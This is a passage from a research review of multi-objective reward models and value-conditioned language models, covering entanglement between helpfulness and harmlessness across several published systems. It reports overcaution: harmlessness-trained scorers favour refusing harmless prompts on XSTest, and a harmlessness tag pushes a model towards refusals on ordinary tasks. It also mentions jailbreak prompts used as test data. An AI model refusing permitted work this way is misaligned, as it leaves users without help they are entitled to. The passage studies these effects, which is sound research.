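Suppose a reward model generalized perfectly, predicting crowdworkers' choices on swapped pairings with the same 68% accuracy as on matched ones. Crowdworkers and GPT-3.5 agree 63% of the time, so if the model's errors were unrelated to their disagreements, it would match GPT-3.5's labels only 0.68 × 0.63 + 0.32 × 0.37, or about 55%, of the time. That is barely more than the models scored. The assumption is pessimistic, because crowdworkers' mistakes lower both the 68% and the 63%. If crowdworkers chose the truly better answer 80% of the time and everyone's mistakes were independent, the expected match with GPT-3.5's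 labels would be about 63%. The right benchmark for the models at ρ = 1 is therefore somewhere around 55% to 63%, but the exact figure is unknown.

The improvement at lower ρ has the same weakness. Training on more swapped pairings also means training on more of GPT-3.5's labels, so the models may partly be learning how GPT-3.5 labels. Using GPT-3.5 to label the matched pairings too would remove this problem. Comparisons between designs at the same ρ are more reliable because all three designs were trained and tested on the same labels. The UltraFeedback experiment avoids the problem because one formula chose the winner in every pair.

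### Training on both values without saying which

Many reward models train on all their data together, without objective labels. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied the effects of this in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, starting from three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, another family of small language models. From each of these six models, they trained some reward models on the helpfulness half of the data, some on the harmlessness half and some on both. They didn't vary the correlation between prompt and objective, so ρ is always 1.

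Joint training usually lowered accuracy, but less so in the largest SmolLM2 model. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out data of the same kind as each model's training data.

| SmolLM2 size (parameters) | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| 360 million | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |

The GPT-2 models show no such trend with size, but Bai and colleagues had earlier found one over a much wider range of sizes. When they gave the harmlessness loss ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The conflict that Tanwar and Atanasova measured may therefore be largely a problem of small models.

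The better results of larger models don't show that they would cope with swapped pairings. Bai and colleagues suggest that their larger models may do better because they are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, they are better at a shortcut that fails when someone asks for the objective not usually paired with that kind of request.

Tanwar and Atanasova also ran their models on standard tests for reward models, including XSTest, which mixes prompts that a model should refuse with harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The harmlessness-only models nearly always favoured refusing, so they preferred the right answer on 98.7% of the prompts that should be refused but only 5.8% of the harmless ones. The helpfulness-only models nearly always favoured answering and scored 11.5% and 91.4%. The jointly trained models scored 86.1% and 63.9%, which is worse than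 the better specialist on each kind of prompt, but they were far better overall at telling the two kinds apart.

The paper's main measure, behavioural retention, is the share of test items answered correctly by at least one specialist that the joint model also got right. It averaged 0.57 on tests of helpfulness and 0.62 on tests of harmlessness, which Tanwar and Atanasova consider low. But if one specialist always refused and another never did, every XSTest item would be answered correctly by one of them, so the joint model would also have to get every item right to reach full retention.

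The specialists also learned preferences that their objective doesn't require. On one set of comparisons from LLMBar, where the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction, the harmlessness-only models chose correctly 64.7% of the time and the helpfulness-only models 22.8%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a scorer harder to deceive. Another explanation is that the harmlessness-only models prefer the less elaborate answer. They chose correctly in only 17.8% of the easy comparisons from AlpacaEval, an ordinary test of instruction-following, where the helpfulness-only models scored 87.4%. If so, both specialists learned a preference for a style of answer along with their value.

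### What the two values share inside the model

To see where the conflict arises, Tanwar and Atanasova ran each specialist on its own kind of data and picked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. Of all the neurons picked in either the helpfulness or the harmlessness specialist, about 50% were picked in both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer.

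Next they set groups of neurons to zero in the jointly trained models and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Neurons set to zero | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both specialists | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons clearly matter most. With 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, but its size alone would hardly explain an eightfold difference on the harmlessness tests.

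Shared neurons could be harmless if they encode information needed for both values, such as what the user is asking for. Tanwar and Atanasova tested this by copying activations into the joint model, first from the helpfulness specialist and then from the harmlessness specialist. They scored each test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, it was −0.04 for shared neurons and +0.09 for random neurons. The two specialists therefore seem to use the same neurons in incompatible ways on harmlessness tests, but there is little evidence of this on helpfulness tests.

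A value-conditioned model might avoid some of this conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova's joint models had no input that named the value to judge, so they could give each answer only one score. A model with an explicit setting could use the same neurons differently depending on what the user asked for. But it would have to learn to use the setting, and training doesn't encourage this when the prompt already reveals the objective.

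### From scoring answers to writing them

A reward model that compares two answers is given both, whereas a value-conditioned model has to produce the answer itself. It may never write one with the requested combination of values, even if it would classify such an answer correctly. Its errors could therefore be larger than those of the scorers above, or smaller if the language model has already learned in earlier training how to write, say, a truthful answer that ignores the instructions.

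The swapped pairings also differ from the unseen combinations that users of a value-conditioned model might request. In the HH-RLHF experiment, the model judges helpfulness or harmlessness one at a time, so the unseen pairing is a value with a certain kind of prompt, not two value settings such as helpfulness 4 and harmlessness 0. The UltraFeedback experiment involves two values at once, but it fixes their weights, so the user has no setting to change.

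Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also knew the objective behind every label. In ordinary use, people choose the answer they like without recording why, and separate heads and an adversary both need that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on the relabelled data without specifying the objective, then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts worded to trick a model into giving harmful help. It scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on harmlessness alone.

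Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide when the training labels conflict, as for an answer that is helpful but harmful. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range instead of the average cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version, without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. The ranking is more conservative, but it doesn't recover the two separate values that a value-conditioned model would need.

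In a related experiment on language models, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had an irrelevant pattern. In one dataset, the correct answers to questions about a passage always contained a date and the wrong ones didn't. Raising the share from 10% to 90% did no harm on that dataset, where average accuracy with supervised fine-tuning rose from 39.9% to 42.3%.

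The result was very different for the pattern in which the preferred response was always "no answer". Accuracy fell from 46.5% to 10.8% after supervised fine-tuning, but only from 30.9% to 28.4% after direct preference optimization. The training settings may explain this difference, since Shuieh and colleagues ran direct preference optimization for one pass over the data at a low learning rate, and supervised fine-tuning for three passes at a higher one.

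The model can satisfy both demands at once in the first case but not in the second. A correct answer can contain a date, so learning the pattern doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas a missing answer can't be correct. Shuieh and colleagues scored only correctness, so their figures don't show whether the first model had started adding unwanted dates. That side effect is the main concern for value settings, because a model might follow the helpfulness setting accurately and still change its harmlessness whenever helpfulness changes.

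A direct test would train several copies of one value-conditioned model on datasets of equal size, with each level of each value equally common, and vary only the correlation between the values. All the copies would answer the same prompts at the same combinations of value settings, including the rare ones. As in tests with withheld combinations, the scorer would need separate training data, and in this case the values in that data would have to be uncorrelated.

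## Tests of models trained on a target score for each value

Nobody seems to have run that test on a value-conditioned model. SteerLM, Controllable Preference Optimization and Rewards-in-Context are three early systems that take target scores. Their developers mostly changed one setting at a time or reported results that don't correspond to any single combination. The papers are from 2023 and 2024 and use language models that are now out of date, but they still show which combinations the developers trained on and which they tested.

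### SteerLM

Dong and colleagues train a SteerLM model in four steps:

1. They train a predictor on 48,800 conversations from Open Assistant. It reads a prompt and an answer and writes out the seven scores.
2. The predictor labels more data, including 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF that have no such scores.
3. A new model learns to write each answer from the prompt and the scores.
4. That model writes further answers, the predictor scores them, and the model trains again on the answers with the scores they received.

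The predictor can add its own correlations in step 2, because it writes the seven scores in sequence and each depends on the ones before it. It also always picks the most likely score, which could make rare pairings of scores even rarer. Dong and colleagues still had good reason to use the predictor, because it evens out differences between strict and lenient annotators. Replacing the human labels with predicted ones raised their benchmark result from 98.1% to 102.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's result.

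Step 4 requests only combinations that already occur in the labelled data, so it doesn't deliberately fill gaps in the grid. Dong and colleagues keep the combinations with quality 9 and sample from them uniformly, so the model gets as many requests for a rare combination as for a common one. They also pair these combinations with prompts that may never have appeared with them before. An answer that misses its target may still receive a combination of scores absent from the data, and that combination then enters the second round of training, which uses the scores answers received, not the ones requested. Dong and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

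The main test of SteerLM used a single combination of settings, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0. GPT-4 scored answers to 80 questions and gave the 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model a total 4.2% higher than ChatGPT 3.5's.

The SteerLM paper tested different toxicity settings on the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had provoked a model into very inappropriate answers. It scored SteerLM's replies with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1.

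| Toxicity setting | Average measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

Measured toxicity rises at every step of the setting, but by only 0.04 across the whole range, and more than half of that increase comes from the first step.

The model may have failed partly because it had not seen this combination of settings in training. If the other settings stayed at their benchmark values, the model was asked for toxicity 9 with quality 9, violence 0 and inappropriateness 0, and very few training answers can have had those scores. The model may also respond weakly to the toxicity setting whatever the other scores are. Repeating the test with low quality and high inappropriateness would help separate the two explanations.

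Dong and colleagues tested the humour setting on only two prompts. Asked for a good way to spend a day, the model gave a long list of activities at low humour. At 6 it added a joke about brushing one's teeth, and at 9 it dropped the list and replied "By spending it with you, of course!" Asked for a joke, it replied that it didn't know any, except when humour was at 9. If the helpfulness setting stayed at 9 throughout, changing the humour setting also changed how helpful the replies were on both prompts. This is hard to avoid with the second prompt, since there is no helpful way to tell a joke without humour, but the first could be answered with a list that is both helpful and funny.

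### Training SteerLM towards the requested scores

SteerLM's training does not check whether a new answer has the requested scores. Wang and colleagues added this check in SteerLM 2.0, which they introduced with HelpSteer2. SteerLM 2.0's training target is the Bayes formula from the section on theory, which multiplies the probability of an answer under an ordinary language model by the probability that the answer would receive the requested scores.

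Their reward model gives a single number for each value, so they first convert it into probabilities for the levels. They rescale the number to *r*, between 0 and 1, and use a Beta distribution, a curve confined to that range, with parameters 24*r* and 24(1 − *r*). The probability of a level is the area under the curve over that level's part of the range. If levels 0 to 4 divide the range equally, an answer with *r* = 0.5 has about a 67% chance of level 2 and a 16% chance each of levels 1 and 3.

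For each prompt *x* and combination *a*, the original SteerLM model, *Q*′, then writes ten answers. Each answer *y<sub>i</sub>* gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{P(a\mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i\mid x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)}$$

Dividing by *Q*′ corrects for *Q*′ generating some answers more often than others. The weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are the target shares of the ten answers. Their current shares are calculated in the same way from *Q<sub>θ</sub>*/*Q*′, where *Q<sub>θ</sub>* is the model being trained. Training raises the probability of answers whose target share is above their current share and lowers the probability of the others.

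If three answers have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of receiving the requested scores, and the remaining factors are equal, those chances are also their target shares. The model in training starts as a copy of *Q*′, so each answer's current share is one third. Target minus current share is +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23, so the first update mainly shifts probability from the third answer to the first.

This procedure could in principle train a model on a combination of settings that has no examples, because the model writes the answers itself. NVIDIA's technical documentation page *SteerLM 2.0* describes a data format in which each record holds a prompt, one string of settings, and the sampled answers with their log-probabilities. A developer could put any combination in that string.

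It would work only if *Q*′ sometimes produces the combination and the reward model scores this new kind of answer correctly. If each answer has a 1% chance of fitting, fewer than 10% of prompts will have a fitting answer among their ten. For the other prompts, the weights still sum to 1, so training favors the answer that comes closest. That might move the model in the right direction over several rounds, but it might also train the model to give near misses when users ask for the combination.

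Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method should in theory sample various combinations, but they used only one because they wanted good answers. It set helpfulness, correctness and coherence to 4 and complexity and verbosity to 2. Two rounds raised the score on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn questions, from 8.17 to 8.28 out of 10. Scores on three other benchmarks stayed flat or fell slightly. These benchmarks measure answer quality, so they give little evidence of whether the model would follow other settings.

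The HelpSteer2 data may allow a test with little new work. Wang and colleagues generated some of its answers by giving SteerLM models randomly sampled target scores, to vary the style, and people later scored those answers along with the rest. If Nvidia kept the target scores, researchers could compare them with the human scores, separately for combinations that the SteerLM models had and had not trained on.

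### Controllable Preference Optimization

Guo and colleagues put the settings in front of the user's prompt as short tags such as Helpfulness:5. They first trained Mistral-7B with supervised fine-tuning on 114,000 examples, about half of them ordinary conversations and the rest with tags. They then used preference optimization on 120,000 pairs of answers, where the choice of the better answer depended partly on the tags.

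They rank answers by the reward from the first section, which penalises distance from a set level, here with a factor of 0.5, and adds the full score for each unset value. Suppose a user sets helpfulness to 3 and leaves honesty unset. An answer with 3 on both values earns 0 + 3 = 3. An answer with 4 on both earns −0.5 + 4 = 3.5, so it ranks higher even though it misses the requested level of helpfulness. Since helpful answers tend to be honest too, the reward probably favours answers above the requested level when that level is moderate.

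Even so, most of the control comes from the second stage. Guo and colleagues set one value at a time and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores at the lowest and highest settings.

| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 4.48 to 6.63 | 8.02 to 8.54 | 5.1 to 6.3 |
| First stage, then ordinary preference optimization | 6.46 to 6.83 | 8.30 to 8.78 | 7.5 to 7.2 |
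| Both stages | 1.29 to 6.92 | 5.36 to 8.80 | 1.56 to 7.64 |

After supervised fine-tuning alone, the tags have a modest effect, similar to that of SteerLM's toxicity setting. Preference optimization that ignores the tags removes most control over helpfulness and all control over harmlessness. When the tags determine which answer is preferred, the range of measured scores widens greatly. The steps between settings are uneven, with measured helpfulness rising by 3.2 points between settings 2 and 3 but only 0.05 between 4 and 5.

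In the paper's main results, setting a target score for one value also changes the model's scores on the others. Helpfulness is the score on MT-Bench, honesty is the score on a test for made-up facts, and harmlessness is the score on 200 jailbreak prompts.

| Setting | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness:5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty:5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
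| Harmlessness:5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Headline result | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

The headline result of 7.69 combines the helpfulness score from the first row, the honesty score from the second and the harmlessness score from the third, and each row is a different combination of settings. An operator who knows in advance which kind of request is coming could switch settings and get all three scores. With the settings fixed, the best average is 6.71, the same as that of Curry-DPO, a baseline trained on the same data that has no settings.

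The low helpfulness at Harmlessness:5 looks like entanglement. The model scores 4.09 on MT-Bench, well below the 6.53 of a plain fine-tuned Mistral-7B, although MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing and reasoning, where a harmless answer can be just as helpful. The training reward is also higher for answers that are both harmless and helpful, because it counts unset values in full. A likely cause is that the harmlessness ratings come from UltraSafety, where every instruction is harmful, so the model may have learned to associate the tag with refusals. The low harmlessness at Helpfulness:5 is weaker evidence of entanglement, since a helpful reply to a jailbreak prompt often has to be harmful.

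Guo and colleagues trained on joint settings. In the first stage, examples with one, two and three tags were equally common. Helpfulness and honesty had five levels each, but harmlessness had only two in the data, so there were at most 50 full combinations. The paper doesn't list which of these occurred, so a reader can't tell which would count as unseen.

Guo and colleagues barely tested joint settings, however. The question about hiding money, described in the first section, is a single example, shown with two tags and then three. Their sensitivity analysis examines control over helpfulness and honesty together while varying two constants in the reward: the penalty for missing a requested level and the weight of each value. As the penalty grows, control improves, while answer quality first rises and then falls. They recommend 0.4 for both constants. They don't report a grid of requested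 levels against measured ones, such as helpfulness 2 with honesty 5.

### Rewards-in-Context

Yang and colleagues write reward-model scores into the prompt. They rescale each reward to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then round it to one decimal place. Their scores range from roughly −4 to 4, which gives about 80 levels per value and about 6,500 combinations for two values. Their data are the 160,000 prompts and answers of HH-RLHF, whose scores cluster near the middle of the range. Few answers are near the Pareto front, where users most want the model's answers to be.

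After ordinary supervised training on these data, the model generates answers to fill the scarce region:

1. Yang and colleagues draw 20,000 training prompts. For each one, they request the maximum on every value except one, and a random level on that one.
2. The model answers, and the reward models score the answers.
3. They discard an answer if all its rewards are below the 70th percentile for that reward.
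4. The model trains on the remaining answers, labelled with the rewards they received, and on some of the original data.

SteerLM's self-training reuses combinations from the data, whereas this procedure targets combinations that the data may lack. It covers only the upper edges of the grid, so combinations with mediocre scores on every value get no new examples. The filter is also quite loose, because it keeps any answer with at least one high reward. With two independent rewards, it keeps about half of a random sample, including answers that are both very helpful and very harmful.

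Users give the trained model a weight for each value, and the formula from the first section converts these weights into target scores. Equal weights set both targets to their maximum. When the values conflict, almost no training answer can have scored that high on both. In one test conversation, the user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists the fake documents to obtain. With equal weights, it gives ordinary advice on applying for a job and doesn't mention the fake identity. With all the weight on harmlessness, it says it doesn't understand the question. The equal-weight answer is sensible even though the model probably never saw that combination of targets in training, but this is only one example.

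In their main test, Yang and colleagues measured average rewards on 2,000 prompts while changing the weights on two values in steps of 0.1. They plotted the results as curves, and their model's curves lay further out than those of two reinforcement-learning baselines. Their method used about a tenth as much computation as the more demanding baseline. Such curves show how good the achievable compromises are, but not whether the model reached the scores in its prompt. At even weights, it can't have reached them if the values conflict. The model later did badly with new reward models, as the next section describes.

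Yang and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method:

- *Generated answers.* Training on the original data alone already gave a good curve, and adding generated answers improved it.
- *Filtering.* Most of the improvement came from the generated answers themselves. Discarding the weak ones helped slightly.
- *Original data.* Leaving the original data out of the later rounds made no clear difference.
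- *Formula for the targets.* Setting each target in proportion to its weight gave a worse curve. Two other formulas did about equally well, although at even weights one requests the maximum on both values and the other only 71% of the way up the range.

These results support generating data for a region with few examples. They are weaker evidence about unseen combinations, because Yang and colleagues didn't separate combinations that were missing at the start from those that were rare.

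Yang and colleagues' most relevant experiment for entanglement, reported in an appendix, tested two pairs of positively correlated rewards, and the method failed on both. In one pair, the reward models were trained on very similar data and had a correlation of 0.60. They measure nearly the same thing, so it is unclear what separate control would mean. The other pair was the length of a summary and the school grade needed to read it, with a correlation of 0.35. A long summary can use simple words, so a model with separate control should be able to produce one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned the correlation and attended mainly to one reward.

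A correlation of 0.35 is low. By the variance formula in the theory section, it raises the data needed to separate two additive effects by only 14%, so the data probably held enough information. The problem may be the combinations the method requests. When all the weight is on one value, it requests the maximum on that value and the minimum on the other. This combination is common in the data when the values conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do, but it is the rarest when they are positively correlated. The good results in the main experiments may therefore be partly due to requesting combinations that were common in the data. In this experiment, Yang and colleagues appear to have trained only on the original data, so it doesn't show whether generated answers would have helped.

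### When the safety setting controls helpfulness

*Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models* (Tuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth system, which has a low and a high setting for both helpfulness and safety. To measure the entanglement between the two directly, the researchers had the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2-chat write several answers to each prompt and scored them with the reward models from its original training. Helpful but unsafe answers were rare, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.58.

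They compared three ways of training on the settings. The first uses the usual likelihood loss. The second, ExMATE, adds a penalty when the model gives an answer a high probability under false settings. This penalty resembles the disentanglement loss in DCG. The third uses reinforcement learning on randomly drawn combinations, with a reward that falls as the squared distance from each requested score grows. The table gives the correlation between the requested and measured scores.

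| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| ExMATE | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.56 | 0.12 |

Reinforcement learning used randomly chosen combinations of target scores, including ones that were rare among the model's own answers. This nearly doubled control over safety but did not improve control over helpfulness. Requesting every combination is apparently not enough if the model seldom writes an answer that fits or the reward model can't recognise one. Tuan and colleagues found signs of the second problem. The reward models used in training rated one refusal that advised seeking professional help as extremely safe and extremely helpful, while a separate set rated it unhelpful. Under the separate set, the helpfulness correlations for the first two methods were 0.11 and 0.13.

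Tuan and colleagues tested for entanglement by changing one setting at a time and counting how often measured helpfulness moved in the same direction as that setting. Except with ExMATE, helpfulness moved with the safety setting more often than with the helpfulness setting.

More data of the same kind didn't solve this. With eight times as many examples, the safety correlation under ExMATE rose from 0.31 to 0.40 on a validation set, but the helpfulness correlation rose only from 0.082 to 0.087. Under the likelihood loss, repeating the rare examples until the combinations were balanced raised the helpfulness correlation from 0.044 to 0.050. It rose further, to 0.068, when the training data included only prompts that had produced answers with at least two different combinations, although this left about a quarter of the data. The scores for such prompts can't be predicted from the prompt alone,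 so the settings are more useful to the model during training. The helpfulness correlations all remained too low to give users much control over helpfulness.

### Whether a direct test exists

A brief literature search in early December 2026 found no study that withholds combinations of value levels while training a conditioned text generator and then requests those combinations. Such a study may exist but use different terminology. The closest studies found withhold something else or train the model differently.

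Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Controllable Safety Alignment*. Their model is given a written description of the kinds of risky content an operator allows, such as violence for a game developer. Each category is in effect a value dimension with two levels, allowed and not allowed, so the eight categories give 256 combinations. To get answers that use these permissions, they also generated training data with a version of GPT-4o whose safety training they had removed, which is one practical way to get examples that are helpful but harmful.

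The training data excluded three categories entirely: weapons, drugs and sexual content. Each answer is scored by its helpfulness, from 0 to 1, and the score is made negative if the answer doesn't obey the description. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.408 on descriptions with familiar categories and 0.293 on those with new ones, a relative loss of 28%. Most of the loss seems to come from the new categories being harder, since the same model without the special training, given only the written description, also fell, from 0.182 to 0.091. Training added 0.226 on familiar categories and 0.202 on new ones, so almost 90% of the benefit carried over.

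That result is encouraging for new values, but it doesn't test recombination, because training included no level of the withheld categories. To test recombination, Zhang and colleagues would need only to keep every category in training and leave out all descriptions that allow, say, both violence and privacy violations.

Two other studies come close. *One Model for All* (2026) tests a conditioned model on weights that were absent from training. Its training set includes the extreme cases with all the weight on one value, and the paper describes the test as interpolation. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses 64 sets of six values but trains a separate model for each set, so the models have no setting for a user to change.

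The smallest direct test would apply the two-model comparison from the section on withheld attributes to Tuan and colleagues' four combinations. One model would train on data that includes helpful but unsafe answers, and the other on data that replaces them with the same number of other answers.

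## Tests of models trained on weights between values

Models trained on target scores learn mostly from existing answers, so they inherit the gaps in those answers. Reinforcement learning on preference weights avoids this because the model writes its own answers during training and the developer can pair any prompt with any weights. Each training step starts with a randomly drawn prompt and set of weights. The model answers with those weights as its setting, and training makes answers with a high weighted sum of reward-model scores more likely.

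If *p* is the distribution that the weights *w* come from, *r<sub>i</sub>* the score on value *i* and θ the model's parameters, training looks for

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\big[J_w(\theta)\big],\qquad J_w(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big]$$

Drawing the weights independently of the prompt also removes the shortcut found in HH-RLHF, where the kind of prompt indicates which value matters. With random weights, the same question about hiding money appears with many different weights, so the model has to use them to score well every time. In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network to predict suitable weights from each prompt, which they expect to make training steadier. But if the prompt largely determines the weights, the language model has less need to use them.

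### How the sampling distribution shapes the result

The choice of *p* matters because all weights share the same parameters and a limited amount of training, so the model may do badly on weights that *p* rarely produces. Suppose 10% of the draws are hard for the model. A change that raises the weighted score by 0.1 on the other 90% and lowers it by 0.1 on the hard ones raises the average by 0.08, so training favours it. If one model could reach the best possible score at every weight, the choice of *p* wouldn't matter as long as it covered the whole range.

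The usual choice for *p* is a Dirichlet distribution, which produces weights that sum to 1. It has one parameter, α, for each value. With two values and the same α for both, the probability density of a weight *w* is proportional to *w*<sup>α−1</sup>(1 − *w*)<sup>α−1</sup>. An α below 1 piles the draws up at the two ends, where nearly all the weight is on one value. An α of 1 spreads them evenly, and an α above 1 gathers them in the middle. With three values, the possible weights form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one value. The draws then crowd into the corners, cover the triangle evenly or form a cloud around its centre. For two values, the shares work out as follows:

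| α for both values | Where the draws fall | Larger weight above 0.9 | Both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Mostly near the ends | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | Evenly | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | Mostly in the middle | 0.2% | 47% |

Lee and colleagues trained a model with each of these three distributions on prompts from HH-RLHF. Of the three, α = 5 was the best for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness, where the front collapsed, meaning that the model gave similar answers whatever the weights. Sampling weights near the ends of the range restored the front.

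Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, had found a similar reversal with a different training method, MO-ODPO. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and training favours the one with the higher weighted score. On harmlessness and helpfulness, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On summaries, scored on overall quality and factual accuracy, a high α produced answers that clustered around a single compromise. Their best settings were α = 1 for the first task and 0.7 for the second.

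The reversal may depend on how strongly the values conflict. Lee and colleagues found that two reward models ranked pairs of answers the same way 26% of the time for harmlessness and helpfulness, 38% for humour and helpfulness on the same dataset, and 44% for quality and faithfulness of summaries. When the conflict is strong, weights at the two extremes require opposite behaviour, and the model needs examples from the middle to learn a compromise. When it is weaker, nearby weights in the middle often favour the same answer, so a model trained mostly there can do well while largely ignoring the weights. Three pairs of values are too few to confirm this explanation.

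If the values hardly conflict, no sampling distribution will help much. Lee and colleagues tried a second reward model for summary quality, and the trained model wrote nearly identical summaries at every weight. Even separate models, each trained for one weight, differed only slightly. A single summary can do well on both values, so changing the weights barely changes which summary is best.

### MAESTRO

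Gupta and colleagues chose α by trying five values for each task. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts it during training instead. An adversary, which is simply a rule for updating the Dirichlet parameters, shifts the draws towards weights where the current model scores worst, while the language model trains on whatever weights it is given:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\theta)\big]$$

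An objective of this kind, which maximises a minimum, is called minimax. The adversary starts from α = 1 for every value, and each round of training has two parts. First, the model answers a small batch of eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution. If *R<sub>j</sub>* is the weighted score of answer *j* and *R̄* the batch average, each parameter changes to

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\,\exp\Big(-\frac{\eta}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j-\bar R)\,s_{ij}\Big)$$

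where η is the step size and *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the rate at which the log-probability of drawing those weights rises with α<sub>i</sub>. Then the model trains on 64 prompts with weights from the updated distribution.

At α = 1 for two values, an even split has *s* = 0.31 for both. If the model scores below average there, both parameters rise and later draws move towards the middle. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 has *s* = 0.89 for the first value and −1.30 for the second. A below-average score there raises the first parameter and lowers the second, so later draws tend to give the first value more weight. For this update only, Lee and colleagues replace each reward with a number between 0 and 1 for how the answer compares with the rest of the batch. Otherwise, a reward model with larger numbers would dominate the update.

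A low score doesn't always mean that a model is poorly trained. Suppose the best available answers score 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1.2 and 1.2 on two values. A perfect model then scores 2 when all the weight is on one value but only 1.2 when the weights are equal, so the adversary would shift towards equal weights even if the model had nothing left to learn there. Comparing each score with that of a model trained only for that weighting would avoid this problem, but it would require all the separate models that MAESTRO is meant to replace.

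Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with five other methods, all starting from LLaMA-2-7B. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups blend the parameters of separately trained models. Rewards-in-Context converts the weights between values into target scores. *Panacea* (2024) feeds those weights into the model's parameters instead of its prompt. The table gives results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, averaged over five runs. *Hypervolume* is the area covered by a method's 11 test results when the two scores are plotted against each other. A point is covered if it is no lower than a fixed reference point on either value and at least one result matches or beats it on both.

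| Method | Models trained | Hypervolume | Weighted score at the worst-served weight | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per weight | 11 | – | – | 101.94 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 1 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO took about as much compute to train as one of the 11 separate models, and its plotted Pareto front matched or exceeded theirs. Its lead over the next best method, Bone Soups, was larger for humour and helpfulness (a hypervolume of 8.87 against 6.98) than for summaries (1.48 against 1.47), where there was less of a trade-off.

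The adversary probably explains only part of MAESTRO's lead. On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO's advantage over the best fixed distribution was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness but substantial for humour and helpfulness. Much of its lead over Rewards-in-Context on harmlessness and helpfulness may therefore come from training directly on the weighted reward. Lee and colleagues also had to write their own version of Panacea, so its result may understate how well the original performs.

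Their attempt to reproduce MO-ODPO shows how much such comparisons depend on the starting model. Gupta and colleagues had obtained a wide Pareto front with PaLM 2, but on LLaMA-2-7B the front stayed collapsed even after several passes over the data. MO-ODPO trains the model only on which of two answers won. If one answer is better on both values, it wins at every weight, and the model learns nothing about the setting from that pair. The method therefore needs a starting model that already produces some answers that are better on one value and some that are better on the other.

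### New objectives and new reward models

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model trained with MAESTRO can follow weights on values it wasn't trained to trade off. They trained one model on harmlessness and helpfulness, then changed the text before the prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse. On the new values, the trained models covered four to five times the range of scores that the base model did with the same text. They conclude that MAESTRO teaches a model to follow stated preferences rather than to give a fixed response to particular values.

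The test is easier than it sounds because both pairs include helpfulness. Humour and harmlessness also affect the answers in similar ways. The humour reward is higher for brief, casual replies than for long explanations, and at full harmlessness the model often gives a one-line refusal. A model could therefore cover part of the new range without being any funnier, by writing shorter and less informative answers as the weight on helpfulness falls. The text before the prompt also describes each value, and its description of humour specifies brief, casual replies.

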